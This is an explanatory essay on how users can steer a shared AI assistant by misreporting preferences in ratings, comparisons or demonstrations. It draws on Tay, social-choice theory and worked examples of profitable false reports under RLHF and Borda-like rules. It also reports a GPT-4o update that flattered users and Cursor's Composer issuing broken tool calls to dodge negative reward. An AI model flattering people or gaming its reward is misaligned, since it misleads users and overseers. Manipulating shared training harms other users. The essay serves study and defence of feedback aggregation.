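# How easily one or a few users can steer an assistant that learns from many

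## Assistants that learn from many users, and what counts as steering them

An AI assistant can learn from the many people who use it. Its developer collects their ratings, comparisons, examples or plain conversation and combines them into a single pattern of behaviour that every user gets. Since users disagree about how an assistant should behave, the developer needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's reports of what they want into one behaviour. A user who understands or guesses the rule may get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want. Voting theorists have known about the same problem in elections since at least the 1970s. With assistants, the questions are how far one user or a small group can shift the shared behaviour this way, and what a developer can do about it.

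The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft designed it to talk like a 19-year-old American and to learn from the people who wrote to it. Some of them sent it racist and other inflammatory messages, the bot began posting its own, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch. Peter Lee of Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" but, as PCWorld reported, did not explain how the attack worked. Many observers suspected a "repeat after me" command, through which Tay would echo a phrase and then also learn it. Only the phrases it learned would have changed how it talked to everyone else, and Microsoft never publicly established how much Tay learned and how much it only echoed. Tay is therefore better evidence of what users will try than of how fast a system learns from them.

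*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) traces Tay's failure to three conflicts that Microsoft had built into the design. First, Tay's inputs were manipulable because it learned from people who knew that a learning system was listening. Ordinary chat logs would have shown how people talk when nothing depends on what they say. Second, Tay's creators wanted it to imitate a normal person, while its users mostly wanted entertainment. Third, the pranksters wanted offensive entertainment and other users did not. The pranksters won this third conflict with extreme content and an extreme number of messages.

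### How one assistant learns from many people

Tay learned from conversation. Most current assistants learn through more structured channels, and a false report looks different in each.

In a demonstration, a person shows the behaviour they want, for instance by writing the ideal answer to a prompt. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts post-training by fine-tuning the base model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some developers ask for a ranking or a numerical score instead. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes even less effort, and it comes from ordinary users in the middle of their own work.

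Users can also give feedback without meaning to. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, records whether programmers accept or reject suggestions from its Tab model and retrains the model on those choices. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar loop for Cursor's coding agent, Composer, which turns users' reactions into reward signals and can ship a new version every five hours. Users can also steer an assistant through shared memory, which requires no retraining. If an assistant stores what one user tells it and consults that store when it answers another, the first user has changed the assistant the second one uses. If the memory is used only for the person who filled it, that person can't influence other users' answers through it.

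How much ordinary users are involved in training varies a good deal. Cursor calls its approach unusual and says that most other providers train on static datasets or use paid labelers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists crowdwork platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork among the places where developers have recruited evaluators. A paid evaluator can misreport as easily as a customer can, so "user" here covers both.

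Comparisons feed into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Conitzer and colleagues called the primary strategy of the leading companies in 2024. The method assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that people choose between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. The developer fits a reward model, usually a neural network, by adjusting its weights until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant towards answers that score well. Fitting the reward model pools different people's choices. If 100 people compare the same two answers and 70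 pick the first, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same whether 70 people firmly preferred the first answer and 30 the second, or all 100 were wavering and each had a 70% chance of picking the first. The standard formula doesn't include who made each choice, so the model treats lasting disagreement as noise around a single shared opinion.

Conitzer and colleagues describe the result as aggregation that nobody can inspect. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* identifies the hidden rule more closely for direct preference optimization, a variant of RLHF that skips the separate reward model. Under idealised conditions, this method favours answers by their Borda score, which is how often a random voter would prefer an answer to a random alternative. The match breaks down when pairs are sampled unevenly or when different evaluators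 judge different pairs, which is common. Still, a developer who uses this method has adopted something close to a known voting rule, perhaps without intending to, along with that rule's weaknesses.

### The assistance game, with one human and with many

A formal model helps show where the temptation to lie comes from. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defined a version of what researchers now call the assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and share a single reward function, but only the human knows its parameters. The robot starts with a prior over those parameters and learns from what the human does. Because they share the reward, the human has good reason to teach the robot and none to deceive it. Researchers have since extended this two-player game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10^400 possible settings of the reward parameters, and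 *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences change from round to round. Both still involve only one human, so the question of lying does not arise.

It came up in July 2020, when Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, put N humans in the place of one. (The paper that discusses Tay followed in December under the same main title.) Each human i has a private reward function Rᵢ. The robot looks for the behaviour τ with the greatest social welfare, which in the simplest version is the sum

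R₁(τ) + R₂(τ) + … + Rₙ(τ), with n = N.

The robot doesn't observe any of these functions and has to infer them from demonstrations. Each human i chooses a demonstration to serve only Rᵢ, so the game is no longer fully cooperative. Even people who never meet are playing against one another, because each person's best demonstration can depend on what the others have shown the robot.

The December paper gives an ordinary example of this conflict. Three possible behaviours give one person utilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and give another person 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle behaviour is neither person's favourite, but it has the largest sum, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others. If the first person leads the robot to infer that her utilities are 1, 0 and 0, the apparent sums become 1, 0.4 and 0.6, and the robot, working as designed, picks her favourite. She gains 0.2 and the other person loses 0.4.

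### What counts as steering

Her false report is a case of steering. A user steers an assistant when a report that differs from their honest one changes the assistant's behaviour, and the change serves that user. Write g for the aggregation rule, h for the user's honest report, r for the report the user actually sends, and u for the user's true utility. Steering requires

u(g(r, others' reports)) > u(g(h, others' reports)),

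with the other users' reports the same on both sides. The yardstick is what this assistant would have done if this user had been honest, which may itself be far from ideal.

The honest report is fairly clear for a rating or a comparison. It is harder to define for a demonstration, where the most natural reading is whatever the person would have done if no system had been learning from it. Clicks are harder still. *Aggregation* gives the example of a smart pantry that records someone eating Doritos whenever they are within reach and infers that this is what the person wants, when the person would rather eat better and is giving in to habit. The inference is wrong, but nobody misled the system for their own gain, so this is a measurement error and falls outside the definition.

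Suppose ten users out of a hundred are blind and need long descriptions of every image. The descriptions are worth 0.9 to each of them, while the other ninety users find them slightly tedious and lose 0.05 each. The total gain is 9 and the total loss is 4.5, so an assistant that maximises the sum provides the descriptions. This doesn't count as steering, because strength of feeling belongs in the sum. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, includes giving extra weight to strongly held values among the defensible ways to design such a system. In practice, though, a developer may be unable to tell from the logs whether a minority honestly feels strongly or is exaggerating a mild preference.

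An honest majority that outvotes everyone else is not steering the assistant either, even if the outcome is bad. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thought that this signal, together with several other changes, had probably amplified the shift towards flattery. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone lied. Users approved of answers they liked, and their pooled approval probably helped to change the model for everyone, so a rule under which no user could gain by lying would not have prevented the problem.

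A very active user is closer to the line between honest feedback and steering. Someone who sends 500 sincere ratings in a month has much more influence than most users under a rule that counts ratings instead of people. If the person would have given those ratings anyway, the rule is at fault. If they are sending more ratings to gain extra weight, each rating is still sincere but the volume is dishonest. Using fake accounts is clearly dishonest, because the user pretends to be a different person with each one.

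A group can also steer an assistant without misreporting its own values, by influencing the electorate instead. Baum defines manipulation more broadly than voting theorists do, as any action that alters society's aggregate values to get a social choice the actor prefers. He sorts these actions by three decisions every such system must make: who has standing to be counted, how to measure their values, and how to combine them. A designer can grant standing only to allies, ask loaded questions, or gerrymander the groups. An outsider can keep rivals from taking part. In Baum's starkest example, an actor kills everyone with competing values, so a system that follows the values of all living people then follows the killer's. If AI systems ever get standing, someone could create large numbers of voters by copying software.

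None of this requires a false report, so none of it is steering in the sense used here. The acts this narrow definition leaves out may do more damage than any dishonest rating, but the two problems need different tools. Rules that protect against false reports take the list of reporters as given, so they don't help once someone has changed the list. Baum also points out that much of what his own definition covers is welcome, such as teaching ethics or helping people to vote. Telling the good cases from the bad requires a standard from outside the aggregation, because the aggregate itself depends on which cases the designer allows. False reports are easier to identify, at least in theory.

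Baum wrote in 2024 that working AI social choice systems were rare and mostly used for research, which is true of systems labeled that way. But if Conitzer and colleagues are right that any reward model fitted to a varied group already aggregates the group's preferences, systems open to steering were in wide use by then.

An assistant can also influence its users, sometimes through the same channel they use to influence it. The flattering GPT-4o is an example. Jackson and colleagues report a related problem at Cursor. Their pipeline discarded examples with invalid tool calls (a tool call is a request to read a file or run a command), so Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In such cases, the developer has to correct what the model learns from users who may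 be sincere. Baum likewise sets aside AI that manipulates people as a separate subject.

### Strategic and malicious users

The remaining hard case is the vandal, a malicious user who wants to damage or corrupt the assistant even if they end up worse off themselves. No reward for honesty will sway them. A strategic user, by contrast, chooses reports to get the assistant behaviour they truly prefer, and will tell the truth when that gets them the best result. The definition of steering can include vandals if damage counts as something they enjoy, but then "serves that user" covers almost any act, and the definition is little help in choosing a defence. A user can care about what the assistant does for other people without being a vandal. *Aggregation* calls such preferences "nosy", and its examples include not wanting strangers to see instructions for building a bomb.

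Defences usually assume either a strategic user or a vandal. Payments and voting rules that make honesty each user's best strategy can keep all strategic users honest at once, but they don't deter a vandal. Robust aggregation limits how far a small share of bad reports can shift the result, whatever the motive behind them. But it typically relies on most reports being honest, and if users gain by lying, the share of false reports may not stay small, because every user has the same incentive.

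The right remedy for what happened to Tay depends on the diagnosis. Microsoft called it an attack, which suggests hostile outsiders whom the company could filter out. Fickinger and colleagues treat the pranksters as users who liked offensive jokes and went to extremes because it worked. On that reading, a filter would have removed the worst messages but left the next group of users with the same reason to exaggerate.

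## How a single user gains by misreporting

Eleven people share an assistant with one adjustable setting, such as answer length, on a scale of 0 to 10. The developer sets it to the mean of what they ask for. Ten of them want 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7, and report exactly that. The eleventh wants 9. If she is also honest, the mean is 4.91. If she reports 10, it rises to 5.0, which she prefers. If the scale had no upper end, she could report 54 and get a mean of exactly 9.

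To find that number, she multiplies her target by the number of people and subtracts everyone else's total:

best report = N × target − (sum of the other reports) = 11 × 9 − 45 = 54

Each report has less effect on the average as more people are added, but without a cap the liar can make up for this by exaggerating in proportion. If reports are limited to a scale of 0 to 10, one report can move the mean of eleven reports by at most 10/11, and the mean of a million by at most 1/100,000.

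People with moderate views have a reason to lie too. If everyone else is honest, the formula gives 11 × 5 − 49 = 6 for one of the two who want 5, so he reports 6 and gets exactly what he wants. His lie is small and would be very hard to spot. The woman who wants 9 lies as far as the scale allows and still ends up 4 points short. But he has to know the others' total, while she only has to know that the mean will fall below 9.

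### Exaggerated demonstrations

The same formula turns up when people show an assistant what they want instead of giving it a number. Many systems that learn from demonstrations describe behaviour by its features, which are things one can count, such as how many steps a robot spends on grass. The learner assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of these counts and that people are more likely to demonstrate behaviour that earns them more. It then looks for the weights ω that make the observed demonstrations most likely. If φ(τ) stands for the feature counts of a demonstration τ, the learner maximises

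ω · (sum of all N people's φ) − N log Z(ω),

where Z(ω) adds up exp(ω · φ(τ)) over every behaviour that was possible. At the maximum the derivative is zero. The derivative of log Z(ω) is the average feature count that the fitted weights predict, so the condition for the best fit is

predicted φ = (sum of all N people's φ) / N.

The learner has averaged the demonstrations, whether or not its designer thought of it that way. In their December 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues use this to derive the best lie. The liar works out which feature counts the robot would produce if it served only them, and takes those as the target. They should then demonstrate

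φ(lie) = N × φ(target) − (sum of everyone else's φ).

Suppose two people are teaching the robot. One wants it to spend 10 steps on grass, and the other demonstrates a route that avoids grass completely. To get 10 steps, the first person should demonstrate 20. If the route is only 15 steps long, that is impossible, so the first person gives whichever possible demonstration has the closest counts. Physical limits therefore restrict exaggeration, as the cap on the scale of 0 to 10 does.

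Fickinger and colleagues show that a user can compute the best lie efficiently. This defeats, in this setting, a defence that voting theorists have pursued, which relies on the fact that under some voting rules a voter would need an impractical amount of computation to find a profitable false ballot. Because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, Fickinger and colleagues solve for how often the liar should take each action in each place at each time step, instead of searching through routes. The rules of the environment become linear constraints on these frequencies (whatever enters a square at one step must leave it at the next), and the distance from the desired feature counts is a quadratic function of them. Standard solvers handle such problems in polynomial time, and the liar can then quickly derive the demonstration from the frequencies.

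The proof covers the lie that best matches the target counts, which may differ slightly from the lie that earns the liar the most. In their July paper, Fickinger and colleagues had called a version of the same solver a heuristic and its output an approximate best response. The running time also depends on the number of states. A small grid has a few dozen, while the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so the result doesn't show that anyone can compute the perfect lie to a language model, though a user can exaggerate roughly without a solver.

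The July paper tested the solver on a 5-by-6 grid with three features, where two simulated people each demonstrated one 40-step route. The second person weighted the features 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person cared only about the first feature, the second did best by being honest, since the two wanted similar things. When the first person cared only about the third feature, which the second did not value, the solver found a dishonest route that served the second person better. The December paper repeated the exercise and reported that the calculation took very little time and that the best demonstration changed with what the other person had shown. Both tests used two simulated people who knew everything about each other, so they give little evidence of how often real users would find such dishonest routes.

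### The bandit apprentice

The July paper also describes a simpler game, the "bandit apprentice", which has no routes or features. Instead, it has a row of levers, or "arms", like those on slot machines. Each arm pays each person a fixed amount, and each person knows their own payoffs, which add up to 1. The robot sees none of the payoffs. In every round, it either pulls an arm itself or lets one of the people choose an arm and watches which one they pull. Its goal is to find the arm with the highest average payoff.

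When there is only one person and they always pull their favourite arm, the robot only has to copy them. With several people, the robot may never find the best arm, even if everyone is honest. In the earlier example, two people valued three behaviours at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each pulls the arm they value most, so nobody pulls the middle one and the robot never learns that it is the best compromise. Fickinger and colleagues prove that in such cases the loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

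A user can gain by misreporting which arm she prefers. Suppose three people pull one arm each, and the robot then keeps pulling the most popular arm, breaking ties at random. One person values the arms at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Of the other two, one pulls the second arm and one pulls the third. If she pulls her favourite, the three arms tie, and each robot pull is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she pulls the second arm, the robot picks it and she gets 0.4 per pull. She loses 0.1 by lying, because she receives the payoff of the arm she pulls while demonstrating, but the robot's first two pulls more than make up for it on average.

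If she cares only about the robot's choice, she can gain in this way whenever her second-best arm is worth more than 1/3. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that this holds for a third of possible payoffs. For the rest, pulling her favourite arm is always best.

### Comparisons from known labelers

People who compare answers submit a long list of choices rather than a number or a route, but they can still misreport. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that fit a separate reward function to each labeler and then combine them. In its model, a lying labeler picks a false set of weights in advance, rather than flipping answers one at a time. She then answers every comparison as a person with those weights would, including that person's hesitations.

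Their first example has two labelers and two possible answers, a and b. Each answer has two features. Answer a scores 1/2 on both, while b scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, so her true weights are (1, 0). Labeler 2 cares only about the second, so his are (0, 1). The assistant adds up the two labelers' weighted scores for each answer and picks the answer with the larger sum. Labeler 1 then pretends that her weights are (1, −1).

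| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, true value | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2, true value | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sum if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 1, value under the false weights | 0 | 0.75 |
| Sum after the lie | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The lie switches the choice from a to b, so labeler 1 gains 1/4 and labeler 2 loses 1/2. Labeler 1's answers to this comparison are only weak evidence that she is lying. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she would choose b over a 56% of the time if she were honest and 68% of the time with the false weights.

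Labeler 1's misreport still works if every labeler's weights are rescaled to length 1, which stops anyone from gaining influence by reporting larger weights. Her false weights become about (0.71, −0.71), which makes b worth 0.53 to her and a worth nothing. Labeler 2 still adds 0.50 to a, so b wins by 0.53 to 0.50. Labeler 1 gains by inventing a dislike of the second feature, which a has and b lacks, so she doesn't need to overstate how much she likes the first.

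A developer could also change the goal to protecting whichever labeler is worst off, as MaxMin-RLHF does. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a version of the example for this method, in which labeler 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2). Answer a is worth 1/2 to both labelers, and answer b is worth 3/4 to labeler 1 and 3/8 to labeler 2, so the method picks a. When labeler 1 again reports (1, −1), she appears to get nothing from a, so the method switches to b, which she actually prefers. She still gains by misreporting, and impossibility theorems from voting theory explain why changing the goal rarely removes the incentive to misreport.

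The second example does much more damage. In round numbers, ten labelers care only about the first of three features, with a weight of 1 each. The eleventh cares only about the second, also with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about the third. Answer a has almost a full unit of the first feature and nothing else. Answer b has almost a full unit of the third feature and 0.01 of the second. In total, a is worth 9.999 to the group and b is worth 0.01, all of it to the eleventh labeler. If she reports a weight of 10 on the third feature and 0 on the others, b beats a by 9.9995 to 9.9990 under the reported weights. She gains 0.01, and the other ten lose a combined 9.999.

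This construction is behind the claim in the paper's abstract that a single strategic labeler can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare", as Kleine Buening and colleagues put it. It depends on the liar reporting with as much intensity as the ten others put together. In their model this is allowed, because the limit on each person's weights is high and the honest labelers stay far below it. With comparisons, intensity shows up as consistency: a labeler with a weight of 10 chooses b over a 99.995% of the time, while one of the honest ten chooses a over b only about 73% of the time. So the liar just has to stop wavering. (The proof assumes unlimited data. With a few hundred answers from each person, a developer couldn't tell a weight of 10 from a weight of 7.)

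Rescaling every report to length 1 would block this second lie, since b's total would then be about 1, against 10 for a. But it would also erase honest differences in how much people care, so the ten blind users who need image descriptions would lose to the ninety who find them slightly tedious. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead replace the sum with a kind of median, which limits what a liar can gain.

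### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that such a model ranks answers by their Borda score, the same score that direct preference optimization uses implicitly.

The reason is again a kind of averaging. When the reward model fits the data as well as it can, each answer's predicted win rate matches the share of comparisons it actually won. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by how often people preferred them to the alternatives. Developers usually add a small penalty on large scores, which disturbs the match slightly but doesn't change the order.

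The proof assumes evenly sampled pairs, unlimited comparisons and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which each option was a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 gave everyone a utility equal to that number. Options from 0.8 upwards gave half the people twice that number and the rest nothing. Average utility rises steadily from 0 to 1, but the Borda score drops by about half at 0.8 because half the people rank the options from there upwards last. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores.

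It is less certain how well this carries over to a real assistant. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, accept the Borda reading but repeat Dai and Fleisig's caution that a language model, unlike an election with a fixed list of candidates, can produce endlessly many answers and changes as feedback comes in.

Under Borda, a voter can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival below its true place in their preferences. Suppose three users rank four answers, W, X, Y and Z, and an answer gets one point for every answer below it on each user's ranking. The first user prefers X, then Y, Z and W. The other two prefer Y, then X, Z and W.

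| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user, honest | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other two users together | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Total if all are honest | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| First user, false ranking | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total after the lie | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The first user makes X win by pretending that Y is the worst of the four, even though both other users rank Y first. In a pooled reward model, she would do this by choosing Z or W whenever either was compared with Y, and she would still choose honestly between X and Y.

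She needs Z and W for this, even though nobody wants them. The more unwanted answers there are, the further she can push Y down. With 100 answers, a user who puts X first and Y last gives X a lead of 99 points over Y, enough to outweigh 98 people who all put Y just above X. That assumes she judges every pair, or a fair sample of them. A labeler who sees two or three pairs for each prompt has far less room to manipulate the result, and she can't choose which pairs she gets.

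Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't test this on people. They point out that voting theorists have long known about the incentive to misreport, and that if RLHF is a Borda count, the same incentive must apply to it. An and Du agree that labelers become strategic once they understand the rule, and list resistance to such steering as an open problem.

Some of these lies would make the group better off. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The few who need the information need it badly, but Borda counts wins without weighing how much they matter, so the assistant learns to leave it out. Suppose 80 of 100 users rank the answer without the grant just above the one with it, and 20 do the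 reverse. If there are six answers, and the 20 rank the helpful one first and falsely rank the one without the grant last, they give the helpful answer a lead of 20 × 5 = 100 points against the majority's 80. The assistant then learns to mention the grant, and total welfare goes up. But people with weak preferences can use the same trick.

### When everyone exaggerates

In most of these examples one person lies and the rest stay honest, but the others have the same incentive to lie. In *The Battling Influencers Game*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues analyze what happens when everyone acts on that incentive, if the outcome is a weighted average of the reports and each person wants it as close as possible to their own target. They look for equilibria, which are sets of reports where nobody can gain by changing only their own.

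The paper shows that an equilibrium always exists. If all the targets are different, then in any equilibrium at most one person reports something short of the most extreme value allowed. Anyone who still has room to exaggerate will do so until the average equals their target, and the average can't equal two different targets at once. So if one person does stop short of the extreme, the average is exactly what that person wants.

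A person who wants a low setting may end up asking for one above the midpoint. For example, one person might want 1 and another 2 on a scale of 0 to 6. If both are honest, the mean is 1.5. In equilibrium, the first person reports 0, the minimum, and the second reports 4, which makes the mean exactly 2.

Wu and colleagues also consider people who want to move the outcome as far as possible in one direction, with no particular target. These people do best by giving the most extreme report whatever the others do, so they don't need to know anything about the other reports.

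A simulation tested whether the analysis of averages also applies to comparisons. Two labelers each judged 10,000 pairs of responses. Every response was a number between −10 and 10, and each labeler preferred the one in the pair that was closer to their ideal. The first labeler's ideal was −0.1 and the second's was 0.3. The learner fitted a single ideal to all 20,000 choices.

With honest labels, the result was 0.103, close to the plain average. The first labeler then found by trial and error that answering as if their ideal were −0.536 moved the result to −0.101. The second labeler responded by answering as if their ideal were 1, the highest the game allowed, which raised the result to 0.209. The first then went to −1, the lowest allowed. This moved the result to 0.024, and neither labeler could improve on it. The first labeler ended up better off than with honest labels, and the second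 ended up worse off.

The first labeler had to change only about one answer in twelve, because pretending to have an ideal of −1 instead of −0.1 changes an answer only when the midpoint of the pair lies between those two values. A developer reading through the labels would have trouble noticing. But the simulated labelers could see all the data and rerun the training as often as they liked, which few real users can do.

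The eleven people from the beginning also have an equilibrium. The five who want less than 5 all report 0, and the four who want more than 5 all report 10. The two who want exactly 5 report any two numbers that add up to 15, such as 7.5 each. The mean is 5.0, close to the 4.91 that honest reports would have produced. But the developer can no longer tell the person who wants 2 from the people who want 4, and a fairly even spread of opinion now looks like two opposed camps. Nobody gains by being the first to return to honesty. If the person who wants 2 reports 2, the mean rises to 5.18, which is further from what they want.

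## Why no general rule removes the incentive to misreport

Means, sums and Borda counts all reward some false reports, and so do most rules that pick one winner from ranked ballots without using chance. Allan Gibbard, a philosopher, and Mark Satterthwaite, an economist, independently proved in 1973 and 1975 that under any such rule some voter can gain by lying in some situation, unless one voter always gets their way or the rule has at most two possible outcomes.

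For example, a lawyer, a publicist and an engineer might share a writing assistant that can be formal, friendly or terse.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | formal | friendly | terse |
| Publicist | friendly | terse | formal |
| Engineer | terse | formal | friendly |

Suppose the developer promises only that a style wins if two of the three users rank it first. Here each style has one first place, so the promise doesn't settle the choice, and whichever style the developer picks, one user could have done better by lying. If the developer picks formal, the publicist gets her last choice. She could get her second choice by ranking terse first, which would give it two first places. Similarly, if the developer picks friendly, the engineer gains by ranking formal first, and if the developer picks terse, the lawyer gains by ranking friendly first.

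The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also covers rules without this guarantee. The only rules it leaves that never reward misreporting are unattractive, because they are either dictatorial or confined to two fixed outcomes, which Gibbard calls "duples". A rule is dictatorial if one particular voter always gets their favourite among the outcomes the rule can produce. The dictator does best by being honest, and the other voters can at most break the dictator's ties. Majority voting between two answers is a duple, and it gives no one a reason to misreport, because a vote for the answer a person likes less can only help that answer win.

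### Rules that use chance

A developer could also leave part of the decision to chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives three examples in which no voter gains by misreporting. The organiser can draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice, draw two alternatives at random and hold a majority vote between them, or toss a coin to decide which of these methods to use. Gibbard called these schemes unattractive, but proved that every strategyproof rule for ranked ballots is a similar lottery over rules that each either depend on a single voter's ballot or allow only two fixed outcomes.

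If there are at least three alternatives and the rule must never choose one that everybody ranks below another, the only strategyproof rule left is random dictatorship, in which the organiser draws a voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite. This can leave everyone worse off than a compromise would. In the earlier example of two people with opposite favourites, random dictatorship gives each person 0.3 on average, while the compromise gives each 0.4. Gibbard showed that a more complex lottery can't solve this, because any strategyproof rule that never chooses a lottery when everyone would prefer another must make one fixed person the dictator.

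### From ballots to demonstrations and comparisons

People who teach an assistant don't usually submit rankings, but in 1978 Gibbard extended his result to systems where people can submit other things. Fickinger and colleagues apply this version to demonstrations. With a finite number of places, actions and time steps, there are finitely many possible routes, which serve as the alternatives. Each person submits one route, and the robot turns the submissions into probabilities of taking each route. The theorem concerns whether each person has a demonstration that is best whatever the others show, so nobody has to define an honest demonstration. Under a technical condition that excludes demonstrations that are best only for a very exact set of preferences, the only systems that offer this are again lotteries over duples and rules that depend on only one person's submission.

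Gibbard's theorem lets voters have any preferences over the alternatives, but a reward that adds up step by step rules some preferences out. Fickinger and colleagues don't address this difference. Suppose a route has two forks and the paths rejoin in between, so that how much a person likes the second turn doesn't depend on the first. Three demonstrators could then settle each fork by majority. This rule can select any of the four routes, has no dictator and gives nobody a reason to lie. Such a rule is harder to find for a chat assistant, because its "state" is everything written so far. The reward for the last word can depend on the whole answer, so people can rank complete answers in any order.

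Kleine Buening and colleagues make the same connection for comparisons by turning an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an action the assistant can take, such as an answer, and each voter becomes a labeler. Each action has its own feature, so a labeler's weights can express any ranking. If a training method kept all labelers honest, it could also be used to run an election in which all voters are honest, so the theorem limits which training methods can do this.

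### The price of complete honesty

The same construction shows how much welfare an honest method can lose. Suppose each of k labelers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that labeler. They all have the same second choice, worth 1 − δ to each of them, where δ is a very small number. Everything else is worth almost nothing to them. The average welfare is then

shared second choice: 1 − δ

any one labeler's favourite: about 1/k.

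With ten labelers and δ = 0.01, the best possible welfare is 0.99, and a dictator's result is about 0.10. A dictator picks their own favourite, whether the developer appointed them or drew them at random. As δ shrinks, the dictator's result approaches 1/k of the best possible welfare, and the gap between the two approaches (k − 1)/k. Kleine Buening and colleagues state the same limits for any strategyproof method.

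A duple would do well here if its two answers included the shared one, but the developer has to choose the pair, or a lottery over pairs, before seeing any reports. If any of 1,000 answers could be the shared one, at least one of them has no more than a 0.2% chance of being in the pair. The proof uses an example in which that answer is the shared one.

The proof has a gap because it treats dictatorships and duples as the only possibilities. Gibbard's theorem also allows other rules that depend on one voter's ranking. For example, a developer could draw a labeler at random and then toss a coin to choose between that labeler's first and second choices. No labeler would gain by lying, and an answer that every labeler ranked first or second would win half the time.

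The argument holds if the list of favourites is longer. Suppose every labeler has 99 private favourites worth close to 1 and ranks the shared answer hundredth, worth only slightly less. If a rule uses only one ballot and gives that labeler no reason to misreport, it can't give a lower-ranked answer a better chance than a higher-ranked one, because the labeler would gain by swapping them. The hundredth answer therefore wins at most 1% of the time. A rule could favour particular answers, but the developer would again have to guess which one everybody shares. With ten labelers, average welfare is then at most about 11% of the maximum, and longer lists bring the limit down towards 10%.

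Random dictatorship never does worse than 1/k if no answer is worth less than zero to anyone, because everyone gets their favourite at least 1/k of the time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that this guarantee fails when an assistant can also harm people. Random dictatorship does badly when a few people care a great deal and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, as with the ten blind users who need image descriptions and the ninety who find them tedious. Measured against a coin toss between the two options, as in the paper, providing the descriptions is worth 2.25 to the group and leaving them out is worth −2.25. A randomly drawn user leaves them out nine times in ten, for an average of −1.8, so the group would be better off tossing the coin.

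These comparisons are all with an ideal that a developer may not reach if users lie. In the earlier example with eleven labelers, one liar reduced the group's total welfare from 9.999 to almost nothing. Random dictatorship would have kept about 9.1 on average, and nobody would have had a reason to lie.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes voters can have any preferences. Fickinger and colleagues note that the impossibility still holds when rewards are whole numbers with a fixed maximum, so limiting how strongly voters can feel doesn't help. A rule can remove the incentive to misreport if voters can have only certain kinds of preferences. On a single scale such as answer length, for example, people may like a setting less the further it is from their favourite. Choosing the median of their reported favourites then gives them no reason to misreport.

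Wojtowicz and colleagues find another exception to the impossibility result, for an assistant that always chooses between two answers to each question. They assume that a person's total welfare is the sum of what each choice is worth to them. The developer can then hold a separate majority vote on every question. A false vote can change only the answer to that question, and only for the worse from the voter's point of view. With 20 questions, this allows more than a million patterns of behaviour without a dictator. Kleine Buening and colleagues make a similar assumption, that rewards are weighted sums of features, but their labelers face three or more answers to the same question, so the impossibility result applies again.

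Wojtowicz and colleagues show that even ordinary pooled RLHF can belong to this honest class, but only if labelers always judge the same pair of answers the same way, the assistant faces the same pairs they judged, and it chooses between the two answers at random according to their scores. The Borda result is compatible with this because it matters for an assistant that training pushes towards the highest-scoring of many answers. There, a labeler who marks an answer down against one rival also lowers its score against the others. An assistant that writes its own replies is closer to that case.

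Voting on each issue separately also fails when the issues depend on each other. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the example of helpfulness and harmlessness. A very helpful answer may carry some risk of harm, so a person's view on one can depend on what the assistant does about the other.

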